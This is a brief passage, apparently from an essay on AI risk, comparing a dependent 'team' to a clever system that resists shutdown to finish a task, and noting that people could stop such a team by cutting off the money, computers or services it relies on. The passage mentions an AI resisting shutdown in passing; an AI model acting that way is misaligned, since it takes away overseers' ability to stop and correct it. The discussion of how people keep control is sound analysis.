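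Such a team wouldn't necessarily be harder to stop than a clever system that resisted shutdown to complete a task. Precariousness is also a weakness, since a bacterium dies without food however well it swims. People could stop the team by cutting off the money, computers or services it depended on, but they would have to know which of these it could replace.
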